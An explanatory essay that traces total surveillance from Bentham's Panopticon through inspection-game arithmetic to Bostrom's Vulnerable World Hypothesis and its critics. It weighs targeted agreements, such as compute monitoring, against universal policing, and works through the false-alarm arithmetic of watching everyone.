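# Total Global Surveillance as the Extreme Form of Coordination, and the Case for Targeted Agreements

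## What total surveillance is and how it relates to coordination

Total surveillance is the continuous monitoring of everyone, or of every actor able to cause a catastrophe, combined with the power to stop them. No society has ever fully achieved it. The idea grew out of prison design and political theory, and it resurfaced when philosophers began to ask what a society could do if a new technology let a handful of people kill millions. The best-known modern proposal, in Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), relies on what he calls "real-time surveillance and interception". The main alternative is a targeted agreement, which limits and monitors only a few named dangerous activities. Both are meant to solve a coordination problem, in which several actors would all do better by keeping to some course but each is tempted to abandon it.

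### Bentham's inspection-house

Two English brothers devised the classic design for watching many people at once. In 1787 the philosopher Jeremy Bentham was staying with his younger brother Samuel, a naval engineer who ran workshops on a Russian prince's estate at Krichev, in what is now Belarus. Samuel wanted a building in which one person could oversee a whole workforce. Jeremy thought the design would also suit a prison, and described it in a series of letters that he published in 1791 as *Panopticon*. *Panopticon* also proposed the building for workhouses, factories, hospitals, madhouses and schools.

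The building is a ring of cells around a central lodge. Bentham's example is 100 feet across, with 48 cells to a storey. Each cell spans the full depth of the ring, with a window on the outer side and an iron grating on the inner, so daylight makes the prisoner visible from the centre. Walls between the cells keep the prisoners from seeing one another. The lodge has blinds on its windows and partitions inside, because light passing straight through it would show the prisoners whether anyone was there. At night, lamps with reflectors light the cells.

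Bentham admitted that nobody could watch every prisoner at every instant. The next best thing, he wrote, was for each prisoner always to have reason to think he was being watched and no way to find out otherwise. A single inspector could then govern a crowd, because prisoners who were unsure whether he was watching would mostly behave as if he were. But Bentham thought this belief would last only if it was backed by real watching. Prisoners would try a small offence, then a larger one if the first went unpunished, and would soon learn to tell loose inspection from strict. Bentham therefore wanted each man actually under observation for as much of the time as possible.

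The design did badly as a building. Philip Steadman (2012), in *Samuel Bentham's Panopticon*, recounts that Jeremy Bentham lobbied for twenty years without getting his prison built in England, and counts barely a dozen truly panoptical prisons anywhere in the two centuries since. The problem was that prisoners could see the guards. At Stateville, an early twentieth-century Illinois prison, guards sat in a glazed post in the middle of a large round building lined with barred cells, and a former inmate remembered that the prisoners always knew where the guard was. Architects built hundreds of radial prisons, which gave up the central view into every cell. Their cells had solid doors with peepholes that a guard could approach unseen, which came closer to what Bentham wanted than his own plan did.

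The Panopticon owes much of its present fame to the French philosopher Michel Foucault's *Discipline and Punish* (1975). Foucault's chapter "Panopticism" opens with orders issued for a plague-stricken town a century before Bentham. An official locks each family into its house from outside and takes the key. Every day he calls the inhabitants to their windows by name, and anyone who leaves risks death. Foucault contrasts this with the Panopticon, which he presents as gentler and more durable because its surveillance is "permanent in its effects, even if it is discontinuous in its action". A prisoner who knows that he may be seen at any moment begins to police himself. It hardly matters why someone is watching from the tower, or whether that person is a visitor or a servant.

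Foucault saw this as a general model of power that could spread from prisons to schools, workshops and eventually a whole society. He called it a diagram with all friction removed, so Stateville's troubles do not refute him, though they should worry anyone who intends to build such a system. Gehring argues in *The Inverted Eye* that later readers have misread Foucault by focusing too much on visibility and its effect on the person watched.

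### An arms race and the price of cheating

Suppose two rival states can each build a new weapon. If neither builds it, neither gains or loses anything. If only one builds it, that state gains 10 and its rival loses 20. If both build it, neither gains an advantage but both have to pay for the weapons, so each loses 5. Each state is better off building whatever the other does, since a gain of 10 is better than zero and a loss of 5 is better than a loss of 20. So both build and lose 5, when they could have stayed at zero. Promising not to build changes little while neither can see whether the other is keeping its word.

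The terms surveillance, verification, deterrence and interception describe different possible remedies but are often confused. Surveillance is gathering information about what people or organisations do, with or without their consent, for example with a hidden camera in a rival's weapons factory. Verification is how the parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it, for example by sending an inspector whom a treaty admits to the same factory. Deterrence prevents an act by making the actor expect to lose from it, as the threat of sanctions is meant to do. Interception stops an act before it does harm, whatever the actor expected, as when a raid seizes the weapons parts.

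Since the early 1960s, when the US arms control agency commissioned the first serious studies, game theorists have worked on how good verification has to be. Their models are called inspection games. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines these as games in which an inspector checks whether another party is keeping a legal obligation that it may have an interest in breaking.

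Let G be what a party gains by cheating undetected, L what it loses if the inspector catches it, and p the probability that the inspector does. A party that complies gets zero. One that cheats can expect, on average,

(1 − p)G − pL.

Complying is at least as good when this sum is zero or less, which means that G is no greater than p(G + L), or

p ≥ G / (G + L).

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same threshold for arms control treaties, stated as the largest chance of escape that still keeps a state honest. With the penalty fixed at 10, the requirement climbs quickly as the prize grows:

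| Gain from undetected cheating (G) | Loss if caught (L) | Detection probability needed (p) | Tolerable chance of escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 1 in 2 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.9 | 1 in 10 |
| 990 | 10 | 0.99 | 1 in 100 |

Total surveillance is the extreme case in which the probability of detection, p, approaches 1 for every act. An ordinary treaty needs a high p only for the acts it forbids.

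The two states in the example are in the table's top row, where a 0.5 chance of detection is just enough to deter each from building, provided it trusts the other to comply. If one state believes its rival is building anyway, it expects to lose 20 by holding back but only 5 by building. Its gain from building is then 15, and the threshold rises to 0.6. Verification therefore has to reassure each state that the other is complying, as well as deter it from building, and states need more verification when they distrust each other.

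Avenhaus shows that false alarms also make better detection necessary to keep compliance worthwhile, because an honest party that expects wrongful accusations has an expected payoff below zero. In his model, an inspector who can only choose whether to check, with a fixed rate of false alarms, can no longer secure full compliance. Full compliance becomes possible again if the inspector chooses that rate and credibly announces it beforehand.

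Raising the penalty is another way to meet the condition. With G at 990, raising L to 990 brings the required probability back down to one half. Bentham stated the principle in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), where he wrote that punishment must outweigh the profit of the offence and must increase as it becomes less certain. The economist Gary Becker built a theory of law enforcement on similar reasoning in *Crime and Punishment* (1974). In his theory, a person offends when the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and effort would bring elsewhere, and the state has to spend more on police and courts to raise the chance of conviction. Heavy penalties seem cheaper by comparison. But there is a limit to what anyone can take from a person or a state, and a state that has secretly acquired a decisive weapon may be impossible to punish.

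Ticket inspection on public transport shows how easily one can overestimate p. A passenger without a ticket saves the fare, but if an inspector comes by he pays the fine instead, so the formula reduces to the fare divided by the fine. If the fine is twenty times the fare, checking one ride in twenty should be enough. Avenhaus found that Munich's figures roughly fitted this rule, yet the city treasurer complained that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. One reason Avenhaus offers is that habitual dodgers recognised the inspectors before being checked, which was also the problem at Stateville. p is the cheater's actual risk of being caught, which can be much lower than the inspectors' nominal coverage.

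### Actors whom no penalty deters

The condition rests on two assumptions that fail in the worst cases. One is that detection comes early enough to cancel the gain. If the inspector detects cheating only after it has succeeded, the cheater keeps G and risks L, so complying is the better choice only when p is at least G/L. Once the gain is larger than the penalty, no probability of detection is high enough to deter cheating. With a gain of 90 and a penalty of 10, a cheater who is certain to be punished still ends up 80 ahead.

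Deterrence also assumes that people want to avoid punishment. An undeterrable actor is someone who would cause mass destruction even if certain to be caught. Bostrom calls such people the "apocalyptic residual" and argues that, if a technology is destructive enough, their existence makes deterrence inadequate, however reliably the police find the culprits. This is a problem even if Bentham was right that everyone calculates, including madmen, because someone who puts no value on his own life or liberty can calculate correctly and still attack.

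Interception requires far more of the watchers, because people's uncertainty about whether they are being watched is no longer enough. The watchers must actually be watching, recognise the preparations for what they are in time, and have someone close enough to step in. Foucault's plague town, with its locked doors and daily roll call, is a closer model for this than the Panopticon.

### Four questions about any system of watching

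Most real inspection systems are far from total. They differ from total surveillance in who is watched, which acts the watchers look for, who does the watching, and what power the watchers have to intervene.

| | Who is watched | Which acts | By whom | Power to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prison | Inmates | Nearly everything they do | Guards | Immediate force |
| Tax audit | Selected taxpayers | Income and payments that the law requires them to declare | The tax authority | Back taxes and fines, after the event |
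| Nuclear inspection | States that have joined a treaty | The handling of nuclear material | An international agency | Reports to governments, which decide what to do |
| City full of cameras | Anyone in a public place | Whatever a lens can catch | Police and private owners | An officer, if someone is watching live; otherwise evidence for later |
| Total surveillance | Everyone, or everyone able to cause a catastrophe | Any act that could lead to one | Left open by the definition | Immediate, before the harm |

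Tax audits and nuclear inspections both work by deterring parties that have something to lose, and *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats auditing and arms control as applications of one theory. Neither system could physically stop a determined violator. Cameras across a city watch far more people, but much of what they produce is recordings, which are of little use against someone who does not care about being identified afterwards. Prisons come closest to total surveillance in the range of acts they cover and the force they have available, which is possible because they hold so few people. A total system would need something like a prison's level of control over the population of a city or a larger area.

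The definition does not specify who does the watching. In Bentham's prison design, the head keeper could see his subordinates as easily as the prisoners, and any member of the public could visit and judge the keeper. This is a good safeguard for a prison, because the visitors come from outside it. If the whole society is under surveillance, anyone who might judge the watchers is also being watched.

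A targeted agreement can reduce surveillance most by narrowing which acts are watched, and advanced AI is now a leading candidate for such an agreement. Developers train an AI system by having computers process vast amounts of data and adjust the system's internal numbers until it performs well. The computing power used to train or run a system is called compute and is usually measured in arithmetic operations. The most capable systems need enormous amounts of it, so inspectors might watch large stocks of specialised chips instead of every programmer.

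## The argument that a vulnerable world needs total surveillance

People whom no penalty would deter are a limited problem as long as each of them can do only limited damage. Bostrom considers what happens if that changes. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than to especially careful or wise technology policy.

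### Easy nukes

The paper's main thought experiment starts from a real event in September 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard read that Lord Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the principle behind both reactors and bombs. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had needed only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

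Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret. But he could not have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. If he and Einstein had persuaded President Roosevelt to ban US nuclear physics outside guarded laboratories, students forced out of the field would have speculated about the reason, some of them correctly, and scientists abroad would have made the discovery independently. The government could then have banned glass and seized batteries, but some glass would have remained for a long time, and extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities. To enforce the ban, the state would have turned to paid informers, raids on homes, continuous monitoring and on-the-spot executions. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one,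 factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build another bomb.

A fact of physics that nobody had chosen protected everyone, though this is not evidence that such an easy weapon exists. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calculates that the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000 as wholesale electricity, so energy is not what makes bombs expensive. He also recalls that Admiral William Leahy, the wartime chief of staff of the US armed forces and a former teacher of physics and chemistry, predicted "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off.

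Nielsen adds an example that needs no change to the laws of nature. A planet has a carbon dioxide atmosphere and widespread magnesium sands, with a thin inert coating on each grain. Fire is almost unknown there. Once the inhabitants know enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and an intense spark, any of them can set the sand alight. Magnesium burns hot enough to break down carbon dioxide, and the oxygen this releases keeps the fire going. Nielsen has only roughly checked the chemistry. If it is right, the inhabitants would have no reason to suspect the danger until they were close to being able to cause it.

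### The hypothesis and its terms

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilization moves far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition".

That condition is roughly the world as it is now, and he defines it by three features. First, states have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make a crime virtually impossible, even one that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. Second, the world has limited capacity for global governance, with no reliable way to solve coordination problems when states' vital security interests are at stake. Third, motives are diverse, with many people and states pursuing money, power or comfort, and a few actors belonging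 to the apocalyptic residual, whom no penalty deters.

Devastation means any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of humanity, and the Great Depression cut world output by an estimated 15 per cent or less. Bostrom deliberately set the threshold below extinction because he wants to know when the harm would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic policing. He thinks even people who distrust government surveillance would accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions.

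He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks nobody could reasonably be confident that it is false. Even if it is true, civilization would not necessarily be doomed. A vulnerability can close, for instance when someone develops an affordable defence, and the word "unless" in the hypothesis leaves room for remedies.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

A Type-1 vulnerability exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. Easy nukes are the standard example. The technology can be harder to use if each attack does more damage. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small bomb, but civilization would probably fall within a few years if the same team could spend that year making a pathogen that killed billions from a single release. Bostrom finds it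 plausible that more than one person in a million is undeterrable, or over 8,000 of the world's eight billion people. A few hundred of them could cause the devastation without working together if each destroyed a city.

In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors with ordinary motives have an incentive to cause the destruction. During the Cold War, each superpower could expect the other to retaliate after a surprise attack, mainly from submarines. Bostrom imagines a "safe first strike", in which submarines are easy to track and missile launches are hard to detect. Whichever side fired first would suffer relatively little harm, so each would have a reason to fire first. The two rival states in the earlier arms race example face the same kind of problem with much lower stakes.

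Type 2b covers damage that builds up from many small acts. The example is a "worse global warming", in which the same emissions heat the planet by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about three. No single driver or farmer could devastate civilization, but each has an incentive to do things that add a little to the warming.

Finally, a Type-0 vulnerability is a hidden risk that leads to disaster by accident, even though the people in charge are well coordinated and believe the benefits outweigh the harms. Bostrom's example is a physics experiment that sets off a chain reaction converting ordinary matter into "strange matter" and destroys the planet. Physicists have calculated that the chance of this is negligible, but calculations can be wrong. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons because they assumed that only one of the two lithium isotopes in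 the bomb would contribute. Both did, and the yield was 15 megatons.

| Vulnerability | Example | Source of the danger | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Easy nukes | A few people with very unusual motives | Preventive policing in every country |
| Type 2a | Safe first strike | A few powerful states with ordinary motives | Global governance that can ban weapons and inspect for them |
| Type 2b | Worse global warming | Great numbers of people with ordinary motives | Regulation within states, and global governance to stop free-riding |
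| Type 0 | Strange matter | Bad luck and mistaken calculation | More caution, provided that nobody less careful follows |

The case for watching everyone therefore rests almost entirely on Type 1. A state can punish polluters afterwards, and it hardly matters if a few escape. When the danger is a first strike, better surveillance of a state's own citizens may even do harm, because the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments strong enough to tax, conscript and spread propaganda.

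Global governance matters for Type 1 as well. If a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, one country without the necessary controls would endanger all the others. Bostrom says that even an otherwise admirable country that refuses these controls out of respect for privacy would be like a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. This extends the argument from total surveillance within a state to total surveillance everywhere.

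### Restricting technology and changing motives

The hypothesis allows four ways to stabilise the world: restrict technology, change people's motives, build extremely effective preventive policing, or build effective global governance. Bostrom thinks the first two are too weak on their own.

Bostrom counts ideas and forms of organisation as technologies, so a general halt to technological development would end almost all invention everywhere. He considers this unrealistic, and so harmful that it would itself be an existential catastrophe. He finds slowing particular technologies more promising. His 2002 principle of differential technological development is to hold back dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that defences arrive before the weapons they counter, or soon after. For example, he says researchers should avoid laser isotope separation, because it could make enriching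 uranium easier, and favour work that helps to monitor disease outbreaks or detect secret weapons programmes. Some researchers may object that somebody else will make the discovery anyway. Bostrom replies that work which doesn't even change the date of a discovery is a waste of time, and that if it does change the date, a month's delay could matter.

But the protective work needs funding, and Nielsen points out that markets undersupply safety because it is largely a public good. He adds that Bostrom leaves this problem unsolved. Nielsen considers taxing technologies for the harm they do to others, perhaps with an "AI danger tax" similar to a carbon tax. Even with funding, as Bostrom accepts, changing the order of inventions is no lasting solution where a defence is much harder to build than the weapon, or where attack keeps its advantage however far technology advances.

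He estimates that halving the number of would-be destroyers would cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how powerful a black-ball technology would be. If it lets an average person kill at least a million people, he thinks the number is about equally likely to be a million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. Halving the number of attackers helps only if the full number would have been enough to devastate civilization and half would not. On a scale where each step is a factor of ten, those cases fill a band log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3, of a step wide. If the technologies that would have been devastating span four steps, halving the number of attackers removes 0.3/4, or 7.5 per cent, of the risk. If one person could use the technology to kill everyone, the number of attackers would have to fall to zero.

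Changing motives works better when only a few actors matter. Closer screening of laboratory staff could help in the first years of a dangerous biotechnology, when using it still takes expertise and special equipment. The ability to launch a first strike safely would be much less alarming if the two powers regarded each other as Finland and Sweden do.

### The High-tech Panopticon

That leaves policing and governance. Bostrom illustrates the policing with a short vignette called "High-tech Panopticon".

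In this scenario, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, and AI software classifies the wearer's activity, hand movements and nearby objects in real time. If something looks suspicious, the software passes the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", a huge office complex staffed around the clock. A "freedom officer" there watches and listens, and may ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view. The officer can also send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. The few wearers who carry on after repeated warnings face arrest or some other penalty.

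People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own, which include most indoor spaces and vehicles. The software blurs intimate body parts and can withhold faces and names until an investigation needs them. Other software and human overseers monitor the officers for abuse. Bostrom deliberately gave the system Orwellian names as a reminder of how else it could be used. In one variant he sketches, 100 randomly chosen citizens see an anonymised feed, and the authorities receive it only if at least ten vote to investigate. In another, only people on a list of suspects wear tags.

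Unlike Bentham's inspector, the system watches everyone at once. Encryption would not help an attacker, since the tag can see his keyboard and screen.

Bostrom says the success of surveillance would depend on how long a weapon takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are and whether they look different from innocent activity. He thinks a state that made full use of existing technology could already deal with a considerable part of the range of Type-1 vulnerabilities. He also thinks universal monitoring would cost under 1 per cent of world output if the price fell to about $140 per person a year.

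Societies might drift into such a system because each new form of monitoring is convenient, or a shock might push them into it. Bostrom expects that if a few great cities were destroyed, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. In his example of preventive detention, a state jails everyone who seems to have just over a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city, so about 99 in every 100 prisoners are harmless. He thinks the political will might never appear without such visible disasters.

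### Building the system before the danger appears

Bostrom doubts that governments could wait until a black ball came into view and still have time to act. Throughout the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear annihilation was a real possibility. Scrapping most of the weapons would have greatly reduced the danger and could have saved more than ten trillion dollars, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. He does mention a success, the Montreal Protocol, which addressed the depletion of the ozone layer. But agreements take time to explain, negotiate and put into practice, and one reluctant state can delay the rest.

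Surveillance has the same problem, because a reliable system would take many years to build and there might be only days or hours of warning. Bostrom imagines a biology laboratory publishing an article in *Science*, and a blogger explaining a week later how anyone could use the result for mass destruction. A state that started building its surveillance system after the blog post appeared would be too late.

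Bostrom suggests that a state could in theory build the capacity for surveillance in advance and leave most of it unused. He concedes that this "turnkey totalitarianism" is risky even if nobody intends to use it, and quotes a warning that a system of home cameras which only a warrant could switch on would be hard to dismantle and dangerous in the wrong hands. To reduce the risk, designers could require several independent parties to agree before the system operates, and could show each decision-maker only the information he legitimately needs. Nielsen similarly aims for "provably beneficial surveillance", which would come with very strong guarantees that it protects liberties while suppressing catastrophic risks. He is hopeful because most surveillance systems so far have had little outside oversight, so obvious improvements remain untried, but neither he nor Bostrom offers a finished design.

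Bostrom also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might reduce the risk of totalitarianism by preventing a worse one begun in a panic. This depends on the panic being likely. If no black ball ever appears, the standby system will have created a risk of tyranny without preventing the kind of catastrophe that justified it. In the blogger example, cameras installed years earlier would help only if someone could teach the software, within hours, to recognise preparations for a weapon that nobody had thought of when the system was built.

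### Where Bostrom stops

Bostrom says that the vulnerable world hypothesis gives a reason to favour stronger surveillance and global governance, and that this reason is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable. He also lists serious dangers of strengthening them, including despotism and conformity, and does not judge the overall balance. Futurism, a technology news site, overstated his position when he presented the work at a TED conference, reporting that he had argued mass government surveillance "will be necessary" to stop a technology from destroying humanity.

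Bostrom suggests starting with partial measures in the fields where a black ball seems most likely. In biotechnology these include background checks and monitoring for staff in some laboratories, better tracking of key materials and equipment, and stricter rules for identifying customers. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, instead of anyone being able to buy a machine that makes it. These measures are targeted in the same sense as a targeted agreement. Bostrom warns that they cover only some scenarios, perhaps only for a time, and that a general ability to stabilise the world may still require fundamental changes in policing and governance.

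Even so, the argument has impressed people who were not seeking a case for surveillance. *Mike Huemer on the case for tyranny*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the philosopher Michael Huemer called it "the strongest argument for a strong state". Brewer (2022), in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, also on the forum, examined the premises and then the costs and benefits, and concluded that worldwide real-time surveillance is not currently a good idea.

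### How many people want mass destruction

Most people who use violence for political ends do not want to destroy the world. *Who shapes global risk*, another forum essay, describes a test by the scholar Émile Torres of who would press a button that would instantly kill every human being. Rebels against a dictatorship would not, because they want to free their people. In *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, Torres distinguishes the aims of killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilization, setting off an apocalyptic war, and causing extinction. Many dangerous actors have only one of these aims. A government can bargain with some violent groups, and those that want destruction for its own sake are probably much smaller and less capable.

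But Bostrom's argument requires less than a willingness to press the button. Someone who would never press it but would destroy one city for revenge or ransom still counts if hundreds of others do the same. The absence of such attacks so far doesn't show that nobody wants to carry them out. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons, and Bostrom thinks they would probably have used them. His figure of more than one in a million is still a judgment about the variety of human character, not a count. The exact number hardly matters for the most extreme technologies, but it could matter a great deal for a weapon that took years of skilled teamwork.

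Torres argued in *Who would destroy the world?* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2016) that mistakes could be a greater threat than terrorism if dangerous technologies became widely available. If 10,000 laboratories each had a one-in-10,000 chance per year of a catastrophic mistake, the chance of at least one in a year would be about 63 per cent, even if nobody intended harm. The High-tech Panopticon could in principle respond to such mistakes, because its software classifies what people do regardless of their intentions, but a careless researcher looks much like a careful one until something goes wrong.

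### Whether attack outruns defence

Many people who worry about a vulnerable world believe that individuals and small groups can do ever more damage. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, computer hacking or financial crashes. He quoted Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than one living 2,000 years ago. He also quoted the futurist Anders Sandberg, whose index of weapon lethality rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb. But lethality per dollar was about the same for an AK-47 rifle as for a nuclear weapon, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

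This is a good answer to anyone who says that the trend is already under way. It is a weaker objection to Bostrom, whose hypothesis concerns technologies that do not exist yet. Data on explosives up to 1930, for example, would not have predicted the atomic bomb. But if past data cannot count against the hypothesis, its supporters cannot cite a rising trend as evidence for it either.

Defence also improves. Cheap vaccines and better protective equipment could blunt an engineered pathogen without surveillance. Faster progress might also make each antidote likelier to arrive in time, though in a simple model the effect is small. Suppose the urn holds 100 balls, of which one is black and one is its antidote, and people draw them in random order. If they draw one at a time, the antidote comes first half the time. If they draw in batches of ten, it comes in the same batch as the black ball or an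 earlier one about 55 per cent of the time. Drawing faster would help more if people could hold out for a while before the antidote came. The model also assumes that an antidote exists. Bostrom suspects that there may be none for nuclear weapons, in which case faster progress only brings the danger forward.

Hanson also objects to arguing from extreme but unlikely scenarios. Lawyers say that "bad cases make bad law", and he fears that such scenarios are an equally poor guide to policy, because other extreme scenarios would favour less governance. He wants people to look as hard for unknown disadvantages of governance as Bostrom looks for unknown advantages. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of the study of existential risk, describes a related problem it calls "response risk", in which the field may recommend remedies that do more harm than good. Bostrom can reply that he claims to have added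 only one consideration, to be weighed against others. That is a fair defence of his paper, but it does not justify a government in building the system.

### Looking into the urn

Nobody can test the Vulnerable World Hypothesis in the usual way, because it covers all possible future technologies. Nielsen notes that even if someone invented a cheap technology that immediately wiped everyone out, this would not prove that such an outcome had been nearly inevitable. He contrasts the hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable are extremely unlikely to appear, even with current policing and governance. Many technology enthusiasts take this for granted, and Nielsen believed it himself for most of his life. He now thinks it needs an argument as much as its rival does. That need is also the best defence of Bostrom's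 caution, since Bostrom claims only that nobody can be confident the world is safe.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that the urn makes invention look random. New technologies grow out of existing ones in steps that engineers can describe, so researchers could replace some of the guesswork by mapping possible technologies, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, and finding the black balls before anyone draws them. He compares this to the knowledge of a car mechanic, who does not know every part in detail but has a good idea of how they fit together and which are likely to fail. Such foresight is sometimes possible. H. G. Wells described nuclear warfare in a 1914 novel that helped to inspire Szilard.

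That example also shows the danger of the method. A map of the black balls would help anyone looking for one, and Bostrom warns that assessing risks can itself increase them by spreading dangerous information. Nielsen thinks something similar happened with AI, where early warnings about the danger seem to have inspired several power-oriented people to start what became the leading companies. Ćirković puts the burden of proof on those who say the mapping cannot succeed, and lists confident predictions of impossibility that turned out to be wrong. But those errors do not show that this task is feasible. Bostrom also points out that assessing a risk reduces it only if somebody acts on the result.

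### Whether surveillance makes enemies

Ćirković's second proposal concerns the apocalyptic residual, which he thinks Bostrom treats too much as a given. He argues that totalitarianism drives a significant part of this group to extremes. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during the Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity, and years later invites an alien civilization to invade the Earth. If the effect is real, expanding surveillance and policing could lead to creeping totalitarianism, which would create more would-be destroyers and so seem to justify more surveillance.

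The evidence for this is thin. Ćirković relies on the novel and on scholarship about the nihilism and misanthropy that totalitarian rule breeds, and offers no estimate of how many people surveillance would turn into potential mass murderers. Bostrom's arithmetic about halving the residual also implies that doubling it would usually raise the risk only slightly. A complete and reliable system would intercept the new enemies along with the old ones, but while a state was still building it, the surveillance could already be making enemies whom the state could not yet stop.

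## Missed plotters, false alarms and the cost of watching everyone

A half-built surveillance system is risky, and a finished one would have to be extremely accurate. Bostrom guesses that more than one person in a million is undeterrable, so the system would have to stop at least 8,000 people. If it stopped 99.9 per cent of those 8,000, eight would still succeed, and if it stopped 99.9875 per cent, one would.

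Those figures are averages. If the 8,000 attempts are independent, a system that stops 99.9875 per cent of them has a 63 per cent chance of missing at least one. To have a 99 per cent chance of stopping every attempt, it could miss no more than about one in 800,000.

The harm from eight successful attacks depends on the weapon. Bostrom's threshold for devastation, 15 per cent of humanity, now means 1.2 billion deaths. If each attacker could destroy one city of a million people, 1,200 would have to succeed to reach that threshold. A system that stopped nine in ten of the 8,000 plotters would keep the toll below it, though 800 cities would still be destroyed, and one that stopped 99.9 per cent would cut the loss to eight. But if a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, catching 7,999 plotters and missing the last would achieve almost nothing. The objection that surveillance must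 be perfect to be worth having therefore holds only for the most extreme weapons.

### A thousand suspects for every plotter

The system also has to leave nearly everyone else alone. Suppose that in a year it wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of innocent people. That makes 8 million suspects, or about 1,000 for each of the 8,000 plotters. More generally, let D be the share of plotters the system detects, F the share of innocent people it wrongly flags, and b the share of the population who are plotters. The chance that a flagged person really is a plotter is then

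Db / (Db + F(1 − b)).

When b, the share of people who are plotters, is one in a million, the chance that a flagged person is a plotter depends almost entirely on F, the false-positive rate. If F is 0.1 per cent, raising D, the detection rate, from 90 to 100 per cent lifts that chance only from 0.09 to 0.1 per cent.

| Innocent people wrongly flagged in a year | Number of people | Innocent suspects per plotter |
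|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 million | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 8 million | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 800,000 | 100 |
| 0.0001% | 8,000 | 1 |

Bostrom thinks a frightened public would accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every plotter. Reaching that ratio requires a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent, which still puts 800,000 innocent people in jail.

These ratios are too favourable to the system because they assume that all 8,000 plotters make their attempt in the same year. False alarms recur every year, whether or not anyone is plotting. If people live for about 80 years, roughly 100 new undeterrable people replace those who die each year, and once the system has caught the original 8,000, only these newcomers are left to find. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, it would then flag 80,000 innocent people for every plotter. To return to 100 to 1, it would have to wrongly flag only one person in 800,000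 each year.

A yearly rate also doesn't show how many judgments the software has to make. Suppose the High-tech Panopticon assessed each person once a minute for 16 waking hours a day, or about 350,000 times a year. To flag only one innocent person in a thousand over the year, it could make at most about one mistake in 350 million judgments, if its mistakes were independent. In practice, they would cluster on certain people, such as a keen amateur chemist who might set off the software every weekend, so it could meet the same target with a somewhat higher error rate.

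The harm done by a false alarm depends on what happens to the suspect. An awkward conversation would harm the chemist far less than ten years in prison. Eight million suspects a year is about 22,000 a day, and officers around the world could easily take a second look at that many video feeds. Most suspects might only have to explain themselves, and Bostrom suggests in a note that a state might just bar people under weak suspicion from getting the equipment and materials for the weapon.

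But a second check clears some plotters as well as innocent people. Suppose two checks make their mistakes independently, and each wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent people. Both would flag only 0.01 per cent of innocent people, which meets the hundred-to-one target. If each check also flags 99 per cent of plotters, both will flag about 98 per cent, missing around 160 of the 8,000. Designers can always reduce one kind of error by making the checks stricter or looser, but this increases the other. To reduce both, they need better evidence of how plotters differ from innocent people.

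### Learning to recognise what has never happened

That evidence is scarce. The designers of a spam filter can train and test it on millions of messages that people have already sorted. The designers of a surveillance system have no comparable set of cases in which someone built a cheap weapon and destroyed a city with it, so they would have to learn from ordinary terrorists and murderers, who may prepare quite differently.

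The shortage also affects testing. If a system catches all n plotters in a test, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that its true miss rate is below about 3/n. To show that the rate is below 0.0125 per cent, the level at which one of the 8,000 gets through, they would have to run the system against 24,000 real plotters without missing one. That is three times as many as the world contains on the one-in-a-million estimate. The operators could and should hire people to act as plotters, but actors can only rehearse attacks that somebody has already imagined.

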